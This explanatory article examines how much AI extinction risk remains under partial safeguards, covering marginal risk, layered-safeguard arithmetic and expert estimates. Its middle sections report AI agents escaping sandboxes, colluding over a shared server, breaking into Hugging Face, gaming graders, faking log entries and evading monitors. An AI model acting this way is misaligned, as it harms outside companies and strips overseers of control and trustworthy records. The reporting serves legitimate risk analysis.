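# How much extinction risk remains under partial AI safeguards, and what level would be acceptable

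## What residual risk and acceptable risk mean

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the probability that AI systems cause the death of every human being, over a given period or as the result of a given decision. Extinction could happen because people lose control of the systems or because someone uses them to cause it. Researchers disagree widely about how large the risk is. Developers and governments mostly try to lower it while development continues. They test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, limit who can use them and monitor what they do. These safeguards are partial because they make extinction less likely without ruling it out. The risk that remains is called residual risk.

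Suppose a company has applied every safeguard it has to a new model, and its staff still see a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented number) that releasing it would kill everyone. Who may decide whether that risk is small enough, and by what rule? The law gives little help. Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable, and NIST, the American standards agency, tells organisations to compare residual risk with an explicit tolerance they have set. But as van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues observe in *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper about autonomous robots, neither text defines "acceptable".

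### Risk before and after safeguards

Older safety-critical industries distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguard, from residual risk, the level afterwards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that many organisations working on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, increasingly rely instead on marginal risk, the amount a system adds to some baseline. The older terms still describe what a single safeguard does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), includes an example. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method could cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. For that method, the first figure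 is the inherent level and the second is the residual level.

Both figures describe a behaviour, though, not the harm it might cause. To turn "under 1%" into a probability of extinction, someone would have to estimate how often scheming leads to disaster and what else might prevent it from doing so.

A low residual risk is also not necessarily an acceptable one. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a developer who has used every available method has not shown that the remaining risk is tolerable, because the best available safeguards may not be good enough.

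### Extinction, lesser catastrophes and the period of time

Discussions of AI policy often use the term "catastrophic risk" for events of very different sizes. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies it to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than one billion dollars in damage, while extinction would kill more than eight billion people. A policy's success with the smaller events may be weak evidence of how well it would prevent extinction. An estimate of catastrophic risk also cannot be used as an estimate of extinction risk unless its source states the lower limit.

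Extinction is larger in scale than a disaster that kills thousands, and it also leaves no survivors to investigate, compensate the victims' families or change the rules. This affects what risk is acceptable, because much of ordinary safety practice relies on learning from accidents. Van Lier and colleagues hold that assessors must consider reversibility as well as likelihood and severity, and that a low probability does not by itself make an irreversible harm acceptable.

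A probability of extinction also needs a time period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. They suggest that twelve months might suit AI because it matches the business year, but that period would leave out the risk from a group that needs several years to develop a biological weapon.

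Risk estimates for different periods are easy to confuse. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that during the public dispute over extinction risk in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. A ten-year estimate like this has to be converted to a yearly one before it can be compared with a yearly limit.

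Let p be the chance of extinction in any one year, given that humanity has survived until then. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance that extinction happens at some point in those n years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 10% risk over a decade corresponds to a constant annual risk of p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. A risk of 1% a year that persists for a century comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Even 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

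The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is doubtful for AI. The danger may be concentrated in the few years when AI systems overtake people in most abilities, or it may shrink as safeguards improve. If a risk of 1% in the first year halves every year after that (again an invented example), the total over all future time stays just under 2%. Someone who accepts "1% this year" therefore needs to know how the risk will change, because a steady 1% adds up to far more over a century than a risk that starts at 1% and falls.

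### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, and marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, partly because it is easier to estimate. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but evaluators can often run the same tests on two models. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They add that analysts should state the increase in absolute numbers, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

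Measuring risk against a baseline becomes a problem when the baseline is itself dangerous. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, gave an example with invented numbers. Each of several developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe enough. If it is safe enough, it holds back any dangerous systems that follow, and if it isn't, everyone dies.

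| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds such an AI | Chance that everyone dies | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

If nobody else were building one, the third developer's system would carry a 72% chance of killing everyone. In a world that already contains the other two projects, the same system adds 2.88 percentage points of risk. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own system adds only that much. Their marginal risks sum to less than 9 points, but the total chance of extinction is 89%, so about 80 points are not attributed to any developer.

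Marginal and absolute risk are nearly equal when risks are small and independent. Williams and colleagues give an illustrative case in which one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second such model could double it. Applying the formula above to two systems instead of two years, two independent 1% risks combine to 1.99%. The second model therefore adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly its full absolute risk. The two measures differ much more when the total risk is already very high, or when the systems are likely to be either all safe or all unsafe. The post makes the latter point in a footnote, saying that developers use similar technology, so if it proves unsafe at one company it will probably prove unsafe at the others. A developer who cites a tiny marginal contribution to extinction risk is then relying on one of these two conditions, both rather alarming,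 unless it is claiming that rivals would take its place.

A separate comment under the post gives a better argument for thinking at the margin, which is that people work on advanced AI because they believe their own contribution improves the odds. If a careful developer really does displace a careless one, its marginal risk is negative, and its withdrawal would make things worse. Whether this is true of any actual company is an empirical question. Marginal risk is a sound concept for deciding what one company should do while the others carry on, but not for deciding whether all of them should carry on, because that decision changes the baseline.

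Baselines can also change. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers don't use the two consistently. Against a post-AI baseline, each new model can seem to add little risk even as the total becomes intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially in this way. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including Anthropic, referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

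Extinction through loss of control poses a further difficulty because it has no natural baseline. Terrorists and hackers were active before language models, so an analyst can ask how much a model helps them, but nobody faced a rogue AI before AI existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explicitly makes this exception. The marginal risk of losing control equals the absolute risk when the baseline is a world without advanced AI, and it is smaller only if the baseline already includes someone else's dangerous system.

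### The range of policies

A society's residual risk depends on its policy. At one end, it could let developers build and release whatever they like, and bear the inherent risk. The next option is partial safeguards, which is roughly the present arrangement. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models, many of which include voluntary measures. The responses in these frameworks range from restricting access to pausing deployment or development.

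Pacing goes a step further. Developers slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but they do not stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the word in a September 2026 essay calling for cooperation between companies and between countries. A halt would stop the development of more capable AI for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Geudens (2026) reported in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A permanent prohibition would ban AI above some level of ability.

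These policies partly overlap. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes partial safeguards under which a developer must pause development whenever its controls fall short of the required level. If the controls kept falling short, this rule would in effect halt that developer's work. It differs from the halts that critics demand mainly in that one company stops based on its own evidence, while its competitors may continue.

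None of these policies brings the risk to zero. Even under a prohibition, existing systems would remain and someone might break the rule. Both supporters and opponents of a prohibition therefore have to decide how much residual risk to accept.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk managers estimate a risk and judge whether it is acceptable in separate stages. In the scheme that Ziosi and colleagues follow, risk analysis establishes how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk evaluation then compares the result with an acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether a residual risk is acceptable. The criterion may be a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood of a given harm. It may also be a requirement to reduce risk as far as practicable, or to obtain the consent of those affected.

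The first stage is a question of fact. It may be very hard, and experts may never agree on the answer, but they can be right or wrong about it. The second is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on people's alternatives and what they stand to gain. Suppose an operation has a 5% chance of killing the patient (an invented figure). A patient with a tumour that is otherwise certain to be fatal will probably agree to it, while one who wants a smaller nose will probably refuse, even though both believe the surgeon's estimate.

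Koessler and colleagues identify three judgements in setting a limit for AI: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of further safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when these quantities are uncertain. They also mention the value of future generations, which matters greatly for extinction risk. Two people who agree that a decision carries a 1% risk of extinction could still disagree about whether to go ahead, and more data would not settle the disagreement if one counts only people now alive and the other counts everyone who might have lived later.

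In practice the two stages influence each other. Analysts choose a baseline or a period before they estimate the risk, and that choice can make the same system look alarming or harmless. Companies also have strong reasons to judge a risk acceptable once it has been estimated, which is why Koessler and colleagues want limits fixed in advance. They concede that a developer with a fixed limit then has a motive to produce a low estimate. Their remedy includes outside assessors and checks by regulators.

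The patient in the example accepts a risk only to their own life, whereas a company that releases a model accepts a risk on behalf of people who have never heard of it. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. A market or even a majority may accept a technology because those affected lack information or realistic alternatives. Van Lier and colleagues therefore hold that whether a residual risk is justified also depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. Nobody could obtain redress after an extinction, so the justification would depend entirely on the decision made beforehand.

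Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit. Campos and colleagues agree, and say that regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other high-risk industries. When they wrote in 2025, no AI developer had stated its risk tolerance as a probability of a given harm per unit of time. Developers still set a tolerance implicitly when they chose which safeguards to apply, but outsiders mostly could not infer it from those choices. In the absence of regulation, Campos and colleagues want developers to state that probability, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from what other industries allow.

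## How safeguards lower the risk and where they fail together

No single safeguard is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe on its own, so developers use several and hope that each will catch what the others miss. Engineers call this defence in depth. The remaining risk depends on how often each safeguard fails and how often they fail at the same time.

### What each layer does

Training for good behaviour is meant to produce a model that refuses harmful requests and follows its instructions when working alone. Developers show it examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, concedes that current methods change a model's surface behaviour without removing its underlying abilities. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals, and users can get past them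 by rewording a request. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a model may piece some of it together from harmless sources, and thorough filtering would make the model much less useful for legitimate medicine and science.

A model's good behaviour can also weaken over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a barrier, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one case, it was told to post some results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment it worked in, and then published the results on a public website. OpenAI found that its models' recall of instructions declined over long sessions, and that extra training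 on this helped.

Testing before release should reveal dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies while the developer can still hold a model back. OpenAI's tests missed the behaviour of the long-running model. Staff noticed it only after they had started using the model internally, and then suspended access. OpenAI said that test conditions never perfectly match real use. Models can also spoil a test by cheating. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the testing organisation METR found more attempted cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly tested model, so much that METR considered its scores nearly worthless. Many developers' safety policies require further safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, a set level of ability, but a developer cannot tell from worthless scores whether a model has crossed one.

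Limits on use control who may use a model, what they may ask of it and which other systems it can reach. They include identity checks, staged release and automatic filters that block dangerous requests. But according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, the UK's AI Security Institute found "universal jailbreaks" for GPT-5.6, meaning techniques that get past its guardrails on many kinds of request. Transformer also says that AI companies run models internally without guardrails, so limits on customers don't prevent accidents in the lab.

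Developers must also protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A thief who copied them could run the model with no monitoring and no limits on use. A little extra training can strip out refusals, so the thief could also remove much of the model's good behaviour. One theft would therefore defeat at least three other layers. Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies guard their weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences.

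Monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour as it happens. After suspending the long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something forbidden. The company tested it by replaying a small set of earlier episodes. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement seems generous, because one of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out first.

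Containment keeps a model inside a sandbox to limit the damage it can do if it misbehaves. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"), reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. An outside testing partner had set up the network isolation wrongly, and the models reached real companies' systems. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. At that rate, about one in 47,000 runs, a single set of tests could produce an escape, because a developer may launch tens of thousands of agents for it. The Decoder later reported that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

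Outside evaluators may find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to see. OpenAI reports that in one test by the UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and made a test server reachable from the public internet without the institute's approval. There was no sign of harm. But outside testing also creates more places a model might escape from, and all three escapes by Anthropic's models also happened during tests that involved a partner.

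Government oversight is the safeguard that could stop a company whose own judgement is mistaken or self-serving. Much of it now consists of testing models in cooperation with the companies. OpenAI has worked for more than a year with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate its models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and these tests have led to fixes. But a government that tests a model as the developer's partner has less power than one that can forbid its release.

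### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three safeguards stand between a dangerous action and a disaster, and each fails to stop the action 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1%, which is a hundredth of the failure rate of a single safeguard.

Independence means that knowing one layer has failed tells you nothing about the others. That is a strong assumption, and reliability engineers have a simple way to relax it, the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that a layer fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. A common-cause failure has probability βq and defeats every layer at once. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − β)q. The chance that all n layers fail is then approximately

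βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

With q and β both at 10% and three layers, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%. Each layer still fails as often as before, but the combined failure rate is more than ten times higher.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

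In the right-hand column, adding a fourth and fifth layer barely lowers the chance that all layers fail together, because that chance cannot fall below βq, which is 1% here. Addressing the shared cause lowers it much more. If only one in a hundred failures were shared, three layers would fail together about 0.2% of the time.

This crude model assumes that a shared cause defeats either every layer or none, whereas a real one might defeat three out of eight. It also describes only a single attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. An AI system can easily make that many attempts and can learn from the ones that fail.

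### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The immediate damage was limited, but the incident is the best-documented case so far of several safeguards failing together.

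Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but all could install software from a shared internal server. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

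The agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other on the shared server. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. Most of this effort went into fooling the automatic grader. Agents trying to learn how the grader worked used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and took over parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they had wrongly inferred that the grader would also check how they had obtained them.

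Agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some refused, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that paused over the harm to a real company, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared server. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. The leaders responsible for the July response had not understood what the messages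 between agents meant. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, so the account of which layers failed comes from OpenAI alone.

| Layer | What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It had rewarded some cheating and probing of systems | New training rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, and for distrusting unauthorised instructions |
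| Limits on use | OpenAI had turned them off to measure the models' full abilities | High-risk tests must run in stronger sandboxes |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning | It did not cover these tests | It now covers all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response to alerts | Staff let the June run continue | Staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
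| Containment | Agents got out through the shared server | OpenAI removed that server from the test environment and added two separate layers of network isolation |

Several of these safeguards were absent because OpenAI wanted to measure the models at full strength. It tested them without the filters, protective instructions and automatic reviews it uses for customers. OpenAI later found that the customer version of the instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings are retrospective. OpenAI had by then improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the monitors would probably do less well against something unfamiliar.

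### The training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI also slowed down because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy.

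A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that run, then suspended all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further with simulated attacks.

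Monitoring worked much better in September than it had in July. 北京商报 reported that an automatic alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came eleven days after the agents first accessed the internet. So in September monitoring did catch a containment failure, as defence in depth requires. But containment had failed again after weeks of work on it, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed too. In October OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

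### Causes that several layers share

A model that can recognise a test might behave well in training, in the developer's evaluations and in outside evaluations, then behave badly in real use, so that one ability would defeat three layers of safeguards. The July agents did something close to this when they reasoned at length about how the grader worked and planned around it. At least 20% of the agents that METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The faked entries METR found were small trials meant to fool the automatic grader, not people. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so monitors that read it might have caught them.

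OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the logs and transcripts are separate records. However, monitors and outside investigators both depend on accurate records, so a model that learned to falsify them reliably would weaken both safeguards.

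AI systems also check other AI systems. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could not have read them in the time available. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. The investigators noticed no lies but doubted that they would have detected any. OpenAI wrote in its August post that it expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". Relying on models may be the only way to keep up, but a flaw common to a family of models could then appear in the system under test, the monitor and the investigator's assistant at once.

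Every layer of safeguards is under commercial pressure, because safeguards compete with products for the same money, computing power and time. There is only indirect evidence that this pressure has weakened them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and says that the security work has caused great cost and delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argues that this overhead will reduce profit margins. A company that falls behind its rivals could save money by monitoring less, testing for fewer weeks and loosening its sandboxes, all at the same time.

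Outside evaluators face a version of this pressure too. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident.

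Alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, can also generalise poorly. A model may behave well in training situations but misbehave in new ones, and it may carry over a habit that its developers never meant to teach. OpenAI believes that training some models to cooperate with other agents through an approved tool led agents to start setting up unapproved channels, which some training runs then reinforced. According to 北京商报, the agent escaped in September even though its training already penalised that kind of escape. Poor generalisation strains every other safeguard, because a model that has learned to search for loopholes will search for them in its sandbox, grader and monitor.

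Failures can also spread from one layer to another. The research model behind the July attack had been trained during a period when agents accidentally had access to the internet and a message board. Some of them were rewarded for using systems in unintended ways. This hole in containment thus became part of the model's training, and in July the model searched for new ones. When one agent found a way through, it shared it with the others, so hundreds of agents did not each have to find one. The beta-factor model does not account for either effect, and both make the layers less independent than they appear.

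### When coverage is incomplete

Safeguards at one company do not protect anyone from another company's model. Suppose five developers each build a system that could cause extinction (again with invented numbers). Four have strong safeguards and leave a residual risk of 0.1% each over some period, while the fifth leaves 5%. If the risks are independent and a single failure is enough, the total is

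1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 5.4%

Almost all of the total risk comes from the fifth developer. If the other four eliminated their own risk, the total would fall only to 5%. If the fifth halved its risk to 2.5%, the total would fall to about 2.9%. The total would be about 0.5% if all five developers had a risk of 0.1%, and about 23% if all five had a risk of 5%.

The layers of one system protect people as long as any one of them holds, so shared causes of failure raise the risk. With several developers, any one system's failure is enough to cause disaster, so shared causes lower the total risk. If the five systems that each carry a 5% risk fail independently, the total is about 23%. If they would all fail for the same reason or not at all, the total is 5%, but nothing the careful developers do differently would then help.

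The same arithmetic applies inside a company. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it considered its riskiest work. The attack came from tests that those monitors did not cover. OpenAI also warns that many other companies' models, including openly available ones, will soon have similar abilities. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how people use their copies or take those copies back.

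## Estimating the risk that remains

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an engineer can with pump failures. Researchers instead ask individuals for their judgement, collect forecasts from many people, multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, or build detailed models of particular threats. All four methods involve judgement, but outsiders can inspect more of it in some methods than in others.

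### Personal judgement

A personal estimate of extinction risk combines everything someone has read, seen and assumed into a single number. A person who says "10%" thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten, but they may not be able to explain how they arrived at the figure.

The best-known recent example began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's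 research on overseeing AI systems, added that the company's more senior employees were generally more worried.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article also included earlier estimates by other prominent people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

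These numbers deserve some weight because the people giving them have seen models that the public has not and know the safeguards from the inside. But people who already feared AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment research, so agreement among alignment researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. Critics also suspect marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That explanation fits Coxon badly, because Coxon had just left, and a public admission that the company has no plan is unlikely to attract investors. The larger problem is that Hubinger didn't show how he reached his figure, so nobody can tell from it how far the risk would fall if Anthropic doubled its monitoring, or how much of the danger comes from other companies.

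Tim Gowers, a mathematician who began studying the subject seriously only in 2026, declined to defend any particular position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he noted that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles, and that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. That calculation depends only on the change in risk, so someone who can estimate what their own work achieves can have good reason to work on safety without knowing whether the total risk is 1% or 30%.

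One way to make a personal estimate less arbitrary is to start from how often comparable events happen. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects benchmarks for human extinction and for AI capturing humanity's resources, many of them yearly rates drawn from events such as asteroid impacts. But it is hard to decide what advanced AI is comparable to. The record is reassuring if AI is one more powerful technology, since no technology has yet wiped out humanity, but much worse if AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species, since humanity would then be the less capable one. The estimate depends mostly on which comparison is chosen, and that choice is itself a personal judgement.

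### Surveys and tournaments

Survey researchers ask many people the same question, with a defined outcome and usually a date, and often summarize the answers as a median. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years was 5%. The mean was about 14%, higher than the median because a minority gave very large figures.

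The survey also showed that such answers depend on how the question is worded. Respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause this outcome at any time gave a median of 5%. Others, asked for the chance that it would happen because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Mentioning a cause probably made the danger easier to picture.

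Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts why they held their views. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, usually with no exact definition.) According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the experts fell into two camps: those who saw AI as a controllable tool gave low probabilities, and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent gave high ones. Part of the difference came from how well each expert knew the main arguments in AI safety. This doesn't show which camp is right, since people who find an argument silly may never read more of it. But it does mean that a median of all AI researchers includes many people who have not thought about the question for long.

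Participants in a forecasting tournament give estimates, exchange arguments and revise their numbers. The largest tournament on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which included specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave 3%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

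In a smaller follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and other members of the same research group brought together 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower, so an average of the two would not represent either group's view.

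Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but they give forecasters little reason to be accurate about extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats a warning that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can safely predict survival because their points will be worthless if everyone dies. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore always predict survival, whatever the true risk.

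### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

A third method is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). They begin with people being able to build powerful AI agents by 2070, include misaligned agents seeking power, and end with an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's rough probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

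Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* starts from survival instead. The three philosophers describe four barriers between humanity and destruction:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
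- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

On this account humanity survives if any one barrier holds. Let T, C, A and O stand for the failure of each barrier in turn. The probability of destruction is

P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T, C and A)

The vertical bar means "given that". If each barrier has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. All the inputs below are illustrations from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who worked through the views of several imaginary people.

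| Imaginary view | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

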